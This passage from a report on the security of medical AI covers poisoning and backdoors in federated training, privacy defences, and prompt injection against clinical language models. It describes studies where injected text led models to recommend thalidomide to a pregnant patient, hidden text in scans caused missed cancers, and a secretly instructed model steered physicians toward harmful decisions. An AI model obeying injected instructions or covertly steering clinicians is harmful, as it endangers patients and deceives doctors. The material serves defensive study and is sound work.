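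An unusual update does not prove an attack. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024) points out in *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* that a malicious participant often looks no different from an honest one with poor data. A children's hospital or a clinic with an old scanner might also send unusual updates for legitimate reasons.

The danger is considerable when the server simply averages participants' updates. *Secure yet fragile* reports tests in which compromised participants planted backdoors in shared models for medical images. The triggers worked on up to 99.93% of marked images in one tissue collection and 100% in another.

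Federated learning hinders detection less when the attacker is an employee of an honest hospital. The hospital can search its own images without sharing them, and poisoned images make up a larger fraction of its collection than they would of a pooled one. But the hospital needs someone who can run the search, and the search offers no protection if the hospital itself is malicious.

### Replacing the average with a median

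*Robust aggregation* combines updates in a way that limits the influence of unusual ones. Suppose five hospitals each propose a change to one weight. Four honest hospitals propose 1, 2, 4 and 5. The table gives the result for three possible proposals from the fifth.

| Fifth hospital's proposal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 3 | 3 |
| 88 (an extreme attack) | 20 | 4 |
| 5 (a subtle attack) | 3.4 | 4 |

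A single hospital can shift the mean by any amount, but it cannot push the median beyond the range of the honest proposals. The subtle attack, however, moves the median further than the mean. An attacker can exploit disagreement between honest hospitals, which often arises when their scanners and patients differ.

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes several alternatives. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest proposed values before averaging. Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours, and FLTrust uses a small trusted dataset on the server to evaluate updates. All of them depend on an assumption about what a malicious update looks like, and newer attacks produce updates that look plausible but still push the model in the attacker's direction.

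*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) tested the median on a medical task. The model turns an MRI scan of the brain into an artificial CT scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy without exposing the patient to a real CT. Four hospitals trained the model together, and a fifth supplied scans for an outside test. The study used data from 102 patients.

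The researchers poisoned one hospital at a time by mixing random noise into its training images. They measured the average error in Hounsfield units, the brightness scale of CT scans, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. These are the errors at the outside hospital when they poisoned the largest of the four:

| Noise in the poisoned hospital's images | Error with averaging | Error with the median |
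|---|---|---|
| None | 107.1 | 108.6 |
| 10% | 120.5 | 108.5 |
| 50% | 207.0 | 113.6 |
| 100% | 787.0 | 130.6 |

Averaging let one hospital make the shared model useless for everyone. Using the median instead prevented most of the damage and made the model almost no worse when nobody attacked. But at one hospital, the error in the worst case was still about 30 units higher than without poisoning.

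The benefit was less consistent with 10% noise. When the researchers poisoned the smallest hospital at that level, the error at the outside hospital was 103.5 with averaging and 108.2 with the median, a small difference compared with the variation between patients. Raggio and colleagues suggest that this much noise may be hard to tell from ordinary differences between hospitals. They worry that small errors in brightness could carry through to the radiation dose, because routine checks mainly test whether the anatomy seems right.

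Random noise is also a crude attack that makes the whole model worse, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the median would stop a backdoor. Raggio and colleagues had only four hospitals, too few to test Krum.

### Why hospitals hide their updates

The server can compute a median only if it sees each hospital's update, but the updates can reveal who was in the training data. Raggio and colleagues tested this with a membership inference attack by the server. The server held a patient's scans and compared the change they would cause in the model with the update each hospital had sent. The attack scored between 0.92 and 0.99 at the four hospitals, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

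Those scores are much higher than the 0.61 and 0.65 that Knolle and colleagues found for finished chest X-ray models. The attacker in Knolle's study saw only the model's predictions, while the server sees how each hospital changed the weights. Raggio and colleagues also gave their attacker the original MRI and CT scans, so they regard their result as an upper limit.

An attempt to reconstruct patients' scans from the updates was much less successful. It recovered the rough outline of the head but no identifiable detail, even though the researchers made the task easier by using one image slice at a time.

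*Secure aggregation* stops the server from seeing individual updates. Each pair of hospitals agrees on secret random numbers, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The masked updates look meaningless, but the random numbers cancel out when the server adds the updates together. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a review of AI for eye care, calls secure aggregation a practical baseline for real projects.

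In the study by Raggio and colleagues, secure aggregation lowered the attack's scores to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54, with no noticeable loss of image quality. They describe these scores as near random, which is fair for three of the hospitals. Guessing would score about 0.5, so 0.23 is as far from random as 0.77, and an attacker who knew that the predictions were usually wrong could reverse them. That hospital had only 15 patients, so its score may also be due to chance.

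This protection conflicts directly with robust aggregation. In the example with five hospitals, the server would learn that the proposals add up to 100, so it could calculate the mean of 20, but not the median, and it could not find out that one hospital had proposed 88. Raggio and colleagues call the two defences complementary, but they tested them separately. More elaborate cryptography can enforce limits on updates without revealing them, but it requires extra computation.

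Hospitals could also have an independent body run the server under a strict contract. It could inspect each update and compute a median, but its staff could also carry out the membership attack. Hospitals that trust one another but not the company running the server might reasonably choose secure aggregation. A large consortium that cannot vet every member has more reason to worry about poisoning.

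Europe may face this choice on a large scale. Abtahi and colleagues expect the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data, to connect 27 countries and about 450 million patients through federated learning. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, and they want these to require robust aggregation. They worry that attackers might compromise three to five countries at once. If five of the 27 updates were bad, the median would still fall within the range of the honest ones, but the health systems will differ enough to make that range wide, which leaves plenty of room for subtle attacks.

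### How differential privacy limits one record

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. It might therefore seem to protect against both privacy leaks and poisoning, since a record with little influence cannot reveal much about a patient or do much harm. The FDA's 2025 draft lists differential privacy among the possible defences against forged training data.

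Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The strength of the protection depends on ε, often called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε is stricter. δ is a small allowance for failure, usually no more than one divided by the number of records. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, adding one patient's X-ray can make any outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

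Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns. At each training step, the software calculates how each image would change the model's weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit. It then averages the changes and adds random noise, which hides the contribution of any one image.

This kind of guarantee suits privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient was in the training data. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, nothing the attacker learns from the model can justify raising that estimate above 73%. If ε is 10, the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee alone offers very little protection.

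Real attacks usually achieve much less than these limits allow. Mohammadi and colleagues report that differentially private training reduced the success of membership inference even at moderate values of ε, although some attacks still worked when the noise was weak. It also degraded reconstructed images but did not eliminate leaks. Unlike secure aggregation, it protects the finished model as well as the updates, so it offers some defence against the attack that Knolle and colleagues used.

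### Why the limit fails for 250 records

A poisoner can add many records, and the guarantee weakens with each one. Start with a clean dataset and add poisoned images one at a time. With δ at 0, the first can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, the second can multiply the new probability by e^ε again, and so on. After 250 images the limit is

Pr[M(D with 250 poisoned images) ∈ O] ≤ e^(250ε) × Pr[M(D) ∈ O]

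Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring a particular backdoor by accident. If ε is 1, a single poisoned image can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. With 250 images, the multiplier is e^250, a number with 109 digits. This puts the upper limit far above 1, and since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The limit already exceeds 1 with 14 images.

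A much smaller ε would restore the protection. With ε at 0.01, 250 poisoned images could raise the chance to at most about 12 in a million. But many medical models already lose a lot of accuracy at an ε of 1, which is 100 times less strict.

The calculation does not prove that the attack would succeed. Shrinking each image's contribution and adding noise may well make a backdoor harder to plant in practice, and only experiments can show by how much. Mohammadi and colleagues found that most medical studies test a narrow range of attacks and overlook poisoning, so the literature offers little evidence on this question.

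In federated learning, differential privacy can apply to whole hospitals instead of single records. It would then limit the combined influence of everything a malicious hospital contributed. But with only a few hospitals, hiding any one of them would require so much noise that the model might learn very little. The server would also have to apply the limit and add the noise itself, because a malicious hospital could skip both steps.

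### What differential privacy costs patients

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured how much privacy protection reduces performance on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. They trained classifiers to detect five findings, starting from models pretrained on other data. The table gives the average score, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

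| What the starting model had learned from | Score without differential privacy | Score with ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs with labels | 84.6 | 66.8 |
| Everyday photographs without labels | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 84.4 | 77.2 |

The starting model makes a large difference. A model already trained on chest X-rays has less to learn from the protected images, so the noise does less harm. Training only a small set of added weights reduced that harm further, by about half on the two collections where the researchers tried it.

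The model with the best scores was first trained on another 153,255 patient X-rays without any such privacy protection. Protecting those images as well, with a looser ε of about 8, lowered the final score from 82.1 to 77.2.

Models trained on other kinds of medical data may lose more accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a skin-image classifier whose accuracy fell from 69% to about 43% at an ε of 3. At an ε of about 10, many imaging models stay close to their normal accuracy, but the formal guarantee then offers only weak privacy and is useless against poisoning.

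Privacy protection may also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) finds, in a simplified theoretical model, that privacy protection adds more error for groups that make up a smaller share of the data. The medical evidence is mixed. Mohammadi and colleagues describe one study of several institutions in which the loss of accuracy depended on how difficult the diagnosis was, not on the size of the group.

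In the chest X-ray study, results were usually least accurate for patients aged 70 and over, but most of the gap between age groups existed without differential privacy. For the best starting model, the average difference between the best and worst age groups was 3.9 points without differential privacy and 4.4 with it. For the model trained on labelled photographs, differential privacy narrowed the gap slightly, from 6.6 to 6.2, but made the results much worse for everyone.

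Even a small added gap in accuracy could make poisoning harder to detect. A manufacturer might attribute a drop in accuracy among older patients to the privacy method when someone had tampered with their records. The manufacturer could check how much of the drop the privacy method explains by training a second copy of the model without the added noise and keeping it inside the company.

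## Whether clinical language models can resist injected instructions

Unlike poisoning, which happens during training, prompt injection reaches a language model through the letters, notes and images it processes in use, so clean training data does not protect against it. David C doubts that any change to the model can stop it completely. The companies that build the leading models have still trained them to resist it, and the failure rates they publish fell steeply during 2026, although those rates come from tests with no named clinical tasks.

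### Why a letter can act as a command

Database injection has a dependable fix because the database can determine what a command will do before it receives the user's text. A language model reads its instructions and the referral letter together, as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the letter and train the model to follow the text outside them and only report on the text inside. But the model learns this distinction from examples, and an attacker can look for wording that makes it follow instructions in the letter. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

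Medical documents probably make it harder for a model to learn to tell injected instructions from legitimate ones. Genuine medical letters are full of instructions, such as "stop warfarin before surgery" or "repeat the scan in six weeks", and a good summary has to include them. Software that deleted every command from incoming letters would remove some of their most important content. To recognise an attack, the model has to infer from the text who wrote a sentence and whether it is meant for the doctor or the software.

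### Commercial models that give medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), from Asan Medical Center and other Korean institutions, tested three small commercial models as advisers to patients. Their study, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, appeared in *JAMA Network Open*. They wrote 12 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make the model give a particular bad recommendation, such as the opioid oxycodone for a tension headache, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

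Each dialogue had six turns. In the attacks, the software secretly added the attacker's text to the patient's message at the third turn. The model made its main recommendation at the fourth turn, then the patient asked about safety and the model replied. Lee and colleagues ran every scenario on each model three times with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacks and 108 control dialogues.

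| Model | Unsafe recommendation after the injection | Still unsafe after the patient asked about safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 (100%) | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 (100%) | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 (83.3%) | 14 of 36 (38.9%) |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

These percentages exclude the 108 control dialogues. The models made the unsafe recommendation in only 4 of those (3.7%), so the injection accounts for nearly all the failures.

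For doubtful remedies such as red ginseng, the injected text used the patient's circumstances to make the remedy sound suitable. For the most dangerous drugs, it included invented meta-analyses or guidelines. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, and the other two models never refused. The article gives a success rate of 33 in 36 for extremely harmful recommendations and 42 in 45 for highly harmful ones, but it seems to have swapped the two. It lists five extremely harmful scenarios, which makes 45 dialogues, so the success rate for that category was probably 42 in 45 (93.3%).

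In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, with a refined attack that altered the patient's first message. It succeeded in 5 of 5 runs on GPT-5, 5 of 5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4 of 5 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the five control runs on each model produced the recommendation. These results show that the attack could work on the best models of the time, but five runs per model are too few to show how often. An attack with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time.

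The design also limits how far the study's results apply to the tampered referral letter. Lee and colleagues put the attacker's text in the patient's own message, as a malicious browser extension might. A chatbot is supposed to act on what its user writes, and nothing indicated that someone else had written part of the message. With a referral letter, the developer can at least mark the text as coming from outside.

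### Hidden text in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, studied a route of attack closer to the letter. Goh and colleagues cite this work as the experiment on malignant lesions. Hospitals often receive scans from outside imaging centres, on a disc or through a shared server, and someone there could write on the image. The researchers took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound, photographs of melanomas and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to report the organ as healthy. Some instructions were in the typed request, some in the image, and some in a different image shown just before.

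| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% of 54 replies | 70% of 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% of 54 | 57% of 162 |
| GPT-4o | 22% of 54 | 89% of 162 |
| Reka Core | 41% of 54 | 92% of 104 |

Clusmann and colleagues measure an attack's success by the increase in missed cancers. They report increases of 33%, 40%, 67% and 51% for the four models, in the same order. They count 594 attacks in total, but the rates in the table are based on 509.

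An attacker would want the injected text to be hard for a radiologist to see. Faint text worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on Claude 3 Opus, which missed 14% of cancers when the text was faint and 69% when it was bold.

None of these four models was fit to look for cancer. They identified the organ correctly in only 59% to 80% of images and, even without an attack, missed between a sixth and two fifths of visible tumours. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the experiment is better evidence about how such an attack could happen than about how large the risk is today.

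### Tampered reference material

Many medical AI systems search a store of documents for those most relevant to a question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This reduces invented answers, but it also lets anyone who can add documents to the store influence what the model reads.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer*, tested this with a store of chest X-rays and their reports. They assumed that an attacker could add entries through routine updates, without access to the model's weights. Some of the added entries had reports with the meaning reversed, some had artificial X-rays, and the most elaborate paired an image with a report that contradicted it. The researchers scored the answers of two small open models by F1, which here combines the share of a model's positive answers that were correct with the share of actual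 positives it found.

| Entries added to the store | LLaVA-Med on one X-ray collection | Qwen-VL on another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.00 | 75.54 |
| Altered reports | 53.73 | 72.34 |
| Artificial X-rays | 59.10 | 76.54 |
| Contradictory pairs, strongest setting | 47.08 | 68.19 |

Scores rose slightly with the artificial X-rays alone but fell by 7 to 11 points with the contradictory pairs. That drop is modest compared with the success rates in the other two studies, but it is an average over many questions, and an attacker targeting one disease might do more damage there.

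A tampered report can mislead a model with a false statement alone, without any instruction, because the model is designed to use what the report says. The same is true of the invented guidelines in the study by Lee and colleagues. A model that had learned to ignore every command in a document would still repeat its false statements, so hospitals have to protect a reference store by controlling who can add to it and checking what they add.

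### How far the rates have fallen

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 both compare the new model with its predecessor. Some of their figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which collected attacks in public competitions to break leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the British and American government AI institutes and of several developers, describe the first large competition.

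| Test | Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks through documents and tools | Success per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | Success within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks | Success within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8, 5.5% | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% |
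| Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | Success per attempt | Claude Opus 4.8, 7.03% | Claude Opus 5, 0.56% |
| Adaptive attacks on computer use | Success per attempt | Claude Opus 4.8, 7.14% | Claude Opus 5, 0.54% |
| Professional attackers against web browsing | Success per attempt | Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% | Claude Opus 5, 3.70% |

The Claude rows are for models without extra filters, and the last three are for versions that reason before answering. GPT-6 Astra had its safeguards on during the Gray Swan test. The two Gray Swan rows also use different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on the smaller set and 27.0% on the larger one, so part of the gap between 2.0% and 8.5% is because the larger set is harder.

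Resistance to injected instructions has improved greatly in a single year. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the model failed 4.7% of the time at one attempt and 33.6% within ten, while some competitors' failure rates reached 92%. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Anthropic's then-latest model succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Superalign lists those numbers under agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the corresponding test of Opus 5, 200 attempts succeeded in one of 14 scenarios, or 7%.

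Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Cheaper models matter too, because Lee and colleagues chose small models for their study on the grounds that clinics with little money use them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than those models on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when operating a computer through its screen.

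Most of these numbers come from the companies that sell the models. Gray Swan's involvement makes the benchmark more independent than an internal test, but the developers still chose which results to publish. OpenAI both trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, so the 0.21% may partly measure how well Astra learned to resist that particular attacker. The 8.5% is a useful check on the 0.21%.

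For a hospital, the bigger gap is in which tasks are tested. The Gray Swan scenarios test whether an agent will steal data, destroy it, compromise a system or move money. Kearns found that narrow permissions already block most such actions. The attacks that still worked after Kearns's redesign changed a diagnosis, and the system cards do not report how often attacks of that kind succeed. OpenAI's card covers injection and the quality of medical answers in separate chapters, but the medical tests it describes do not plant false instructions in a patient's record.

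It is risky to assume that an attack success rate measured on one task will hold on another. In Anthropic's coding test, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were about equally robust, with 0.31% and 0.45% of injection attempts succeeding. In the browser test, the rates were 0.93% and 29.7%. The published tables don't show whether a model that does well on web pages would do equally well on referral letters.

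### What each defence contributes

**Training a model to rank instructions by source** is the main defence built into the model. The developer's standing instructions come first, the user's requests come second, and text in documents has no authority. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to write attacks and rewards the model for resisting them while still completing the legitimate task. This is adversarial training, which is also used for X-ray classifiers, but here the attacker varies wording instead of pixel values.

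OpenAI reports that Astra keeps to the ranking in 99.99% of tests where a user tries to override the developer. Astra's failure rate on hidden text in documents is about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two models differ in many other ways, so some of the improvement may have another cause. Ranking cannot help when an attacker alters the user's own message, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, because the malicious text then has the user's authority.

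**Marking untrusted text** shows the model more clearly where a document begins and ends. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, but gives no measured effect. Clusmann and colleagues tested a related defence, adding a request for ethical behaviour to the prompt, which reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% of 54 scenarios. Neither this request nor a second copy of the model, instructed to look for malicious content and correct the first answer, made a significant difference to the other three models. Extra wording seems to help only models already trained to respond to it.

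**Filters** are separate checks on what goes into the model or comes out of it. They are strictly system-level safeguards, but developers supply them with the model, and their effect is the easiest to measure because one can test the same model with and without them. Anthropic uses probes, which inspect a document or web page before the model acts on it. In coding tasks, probes reduced the success rate of injection attempts from 7.03% to 2.09% on Opus 4.8 and from 0.56% to 0.18% on Opus 5. In computer use, the reduction on Opus 4.8 was small, from 7.14% to 5.11%.

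Anthropic's strongest setting adds a second filter that blocks dangerous outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both filters. In the browser test, this reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and from 3.70% to zero for Opus 5. With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be about 2% of scenarios. The outgoing filter would also have fewer signs of an attack to detect in a clinic. It can recognise an attempt to send a patient's chart to a stranger, but a summary that omits an allergy looks like any other summary.

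All these defences generally do worse against an attacker who studies them and can keep trying than against a fixed collection of known attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed collections give a false sense of security. The attacker's skill also makes a large difference. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%.

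Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario and make up to 200 attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target system works, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone will notice. This is a fair point for software a hospital builds itself, but a weaker one for a product that thousands of clinics use in the same form, because an attacker with access to one copy could prepare for all of them.

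### What a low rate means for a hospital

Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital's summariser reads a million outside documents a year and that one in 10,000 contains a competent injection. The hospital would face 100 attacks a year, and the expected number of successful attacks would be 100 multiplied by the model's failure rate.

| Failure rate per attack | Source of the rate | Expected successes per year |
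|---|---|---|
| 94.4% | Small models tested by Lee and colleagues | 94 |
| 40% | Attacks on the Covid-19 finding in Kearns's redesigned system | 40 |
| 3.77% | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's tests | About 4 |
| 0.2% | Claude Opus 5, one attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2 |

At 0.2%, the hospital could expect one successful attack every five years, with a chance of 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%, of at least one in any given year. A company that supplies 1,000 such hospitals could expect about 200 successful attacks a year. The vendor or a regulator may therefore consider the rate unacceptable even if it seems negligible to the hospital.

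The calculation also assumes that every attack is equally likely to work, which the adaptive tests contradict. If each of the 200 attempts in every coding scenario had had the same 0.56% chance against Opus 5, about 67% of the scenarios would have failed at least once. But only 13 of the 40 did (33%), so the successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. In the computer-use tests, all the successes came from one scenario, where roughly 15 of 200 attempts worked. A hospital whose product had such a weakness would face a success rate nearer 7% than 0.5%, and an attacker who found it could reuse the same text on other patients.

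Whether a 0.2% attack success rate is acceptable depends on what one successful attack can do. It seems tolerable for a summariser that cannot place orders, if ordinary code copies the allergies and current drugs from the record and a doctor still reads the important letters. It is too high for an agent that can change prescriptions without approval, since one successful attack could kill someone and the hospital has simple ways to prevent it. PYMNTS describes an earlier 1% success rate for attacks on an Anthropic model as a meaningful risk, and that rate was for ordinary office and browsing work.

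The more serious problem is that the 0.2% row of the table may be the wrong one for a hospital to rely on. Kearns's 40% comes from small models and a single application, so it probably overstates the danger for a product built on the best models of late 2026. But of the two figures, only the 40% measures changed diagnoses. Until someone repeats that kind of test on current models, a hospital cannot know which figure is closer to its own rate.

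### Whether any rule requires the measurement

Lee and colleagues write that American and European rules do not require resistance to attack or red teaming. That is too sweeping for Europe, because Article 15 of the AI Act covers inputs designed to make a model err. However, the article prescribes no test and does not yet apply to medical devices.

No rule now in force in the United States or Europe specifically requires anyone to measure how often a clinical language model follows injected instructions. An FDA reviewer could ask the maker of a cyber device for results from prompt-injection tests, but most record summarisers and AI scribes never go through premarket review, and the benchmark in the FDA's discussion paper is not binding.

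Regulators could require vendors to measure resistance to injected instructions without much difficulty, because developers already publish rates for coding and browsing, and *MPIB* offers medical test cases that score clinical harm. A regulator could ask the vendor of any tool that reads outside documents to plant instructions in realistic charts and report how often the finished product omits or changes a clinically important fact. The report should give the rates for single and repeated attempts, identify the worst task as well as the average, and include at least one attacker who knows the defences. The vendor would have to repeat the test when the underlying model changes, because the rates in the system cards changed by about threefold to 18-fold between versions.

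VentureBeat suggests that buyers can now base purchasing decisions on published attack rates. A hospital group with enough bargaining power could require the clinical version of the test in its contracts without waiting for a regulator. Small clinics lack that power, which is the usual argument for making the test a regulatory requirement.

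## How likely attacks on clinical AI models are in practice

A hospital that pays for tests of its AI tools has less money left for login security, backups and replacing old computers. Hospitals run on thin margins and struggle to afford advanced security tools, as one hospital group's technology chief complains in the Becker's Hospital Review article *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*. People who would put ordinary security first argue that criminals are known to break into healthcare networks, while nearly all attacks on clinical models have taken place in laboratories. Their opponents reply that attacks on models may already be happening unrecognised.

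### The public record

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately manipulating a deployed clinical AI model to harm a patient, commit fraud or steal records.

The nearest thing to a real attack is a demonstration by researchers on a live product. In autumn 2025 an employee of HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, noticed their doctor using an AI scribe. The company's researchers examined the product and within two hours found a way to combine hidden prompt injection with a serious flaw in the service that produced its PDF documents (HiddenLayer, 2026). The scribe was marketed as secure and fully compliant, and clinics in several countries used it to document visits by more than two million patients a week.

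This account comes from the company itself, which has an interest in making the problem look serious. The demonstration shows that a widely used clinical product was vulnerable, but not that any malicious attacker had found the same route. It also makes the choice between the two kinds of spending less clear, because half of the attack relied on an ordinary software flaw that a conventional penetration test might have caught.

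### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

A successful attack on an AI model looks like an ordinary mistake. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested whether doctors could tell the difference. They asked 225 physicians from 42 countries to make decisions about anonymised neurological intensive care cases with help from an AI model. Each physician used the same model in two conditions. The researchers secretly instructed it to steer the physician towards harmful choices in one and correct choices in the other.

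The hostile instructions raised the share of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%. At least one such decision was made by 190 of the physicians, of whom 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering, even though the cases were in the physicians' own field. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. The physicians worked from case records, however, and at the bedside a nurse or a worsening symptom might have raised doubts.

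A rough calculation shows how little the lack of reported attacks proves. Suppose each real attack had a 1% chance of being recognised and made public, about the share of physicians in the experiment who suspected steering. After 100 attacks, the chance of no reports would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 300, it would be about 5%. On that assumption, the lack of reports is good evidence against thousands of attacks but is compatible with dozens. The true chance of recognition could be higher, since an investigator with access to logs has more information than a doctor in the middle of a case.

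Users also expect these tools to make mistakes. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,514 posts about these concerns from 14 medical communities on Reddit. Human oversight and clinical safety each accounted for around 30% of the posts, and security vulnerabilities for about 7%. The study counted concerns rather than incidents, but it suggests that a doctor who sees a strange summary will probably blame poor software before suspecting tampering.

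American reporting rules do little to correct this. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* quotes the HIPAA definition of a breach, which covers the impermissible "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of patient information. If a tampered letter causes a summary to omit an allergy, and only the patient's own doctor sees that summary, none of these has happened. Manufacturers also have to report faulty devices, but most scribes and summarisers are exempt from this rule, and a manufacturer that doesn't know about the tampering would report an ordinary malfunction.

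Ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment, are much more likely to be reported than attacks on models. HHS presumes that a ransomware attack is a breach, and an organisation has 60 days from discovering it to notify HHS and the patients, according to Mondaq's *Delayed Notification Of Cyberattacks May Trigger HIPAA Breach Notification Rule*. OSF Healthcare discovered such an attack in April 2021, told nobody until October, and later paid $552,250 to settle the case. Victims also learn of the attack from the criminals themselves, who want them to know. The official statistics will therefore overstate how common ransomware is relative to attacks on models, by an unknown amount.

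### The Change Healthcare attack

The case for ordinary security rests on a long record of real harm. The largest attack in that record hit Change Healthcare in February 2024. Change, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. According to *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), given to Congress by UnitedHealth's chief executive, criminals used stolen login details on 12 February to enter a portal for remote access to staff desktops. The portal did not have *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. The criminals moved through the network and copied data for nine days, then encrypted Change's systems.

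UnitedHealth disconnected Change from the rest of the health system to stop the attack from spreading, which also stopped the payments. By 7 March, 99% of affected pharmacies could process claims again, but in May payment processing was still at 86% of its earlier level. UnitedHealth lent and advanced more than $6.5 billion to healthcare providers in the first two months. Nebraska alleges that the outage also halted insurers' approvals for treatment and left some patients without essential medicines, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG's Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*.

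Witty decided to pay the $22 million ransom. The HIPAA Journal reports that the payment failed to secure the data, because the ransomware group kept all the money and its unpaid partner took a copy to another gang. Change eventually told HHS that the attack had affected about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, although the figure may include some people twice.

The attack was exceptionally large, but attacks of its kind are common. In 2023, hacking accounted for 79% of the large breaches reported to HHS, and large breaches of all types affected more than 134 million people, according to the official letter reproduced in New York State Dental Association's *OCR Launches HIPAA Investigation of Change Healthcare* (2024). Large breaches involving ransomware had risen by 264% in five years. In April 2026, the head of the HHS office that enforces HIPAA said that hacking and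 ransomware were still the most common type of large breach. These figures count people whose information was exposed, so they measure lost privacy much better than injury to patients.

### Whether Change had followed the rules

Change broke UnitedHealth's rule requiring multi-factor authentication throughout the group, which Witty described to a Senate committee in testimony reported by ArcaMax. Whether Change also broke the law is unresolved. HHS opened an investigation into Change's HIPAA compliance, but had announced no finding when it last reviewed its public questions and answers in August 2025. HIPAA's current Security Rule does not mention multi-factor authentication, though the pending update would require it. A Nebraska judge has allowed the state's lawsuit to proceed, which means only that the alleged conduct would break state law if the allegations were true. Two shareholder groups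 have also sued, alleging that UnitedHealth ignored security lapses before the attack (Hughes, 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*).

Supporters of compliance can argue that the case shows what happens when a basic control is left to company policy. Witty himself supported mandatory minimum security standards, with money and training for rural hospitals. Critics can answer that UnitedHealth's policy already required the control, but nobody had made sure that every portal had it. Both are right, and together their arguments support a rule that names the control and inspections that test whether someone can log in without it.

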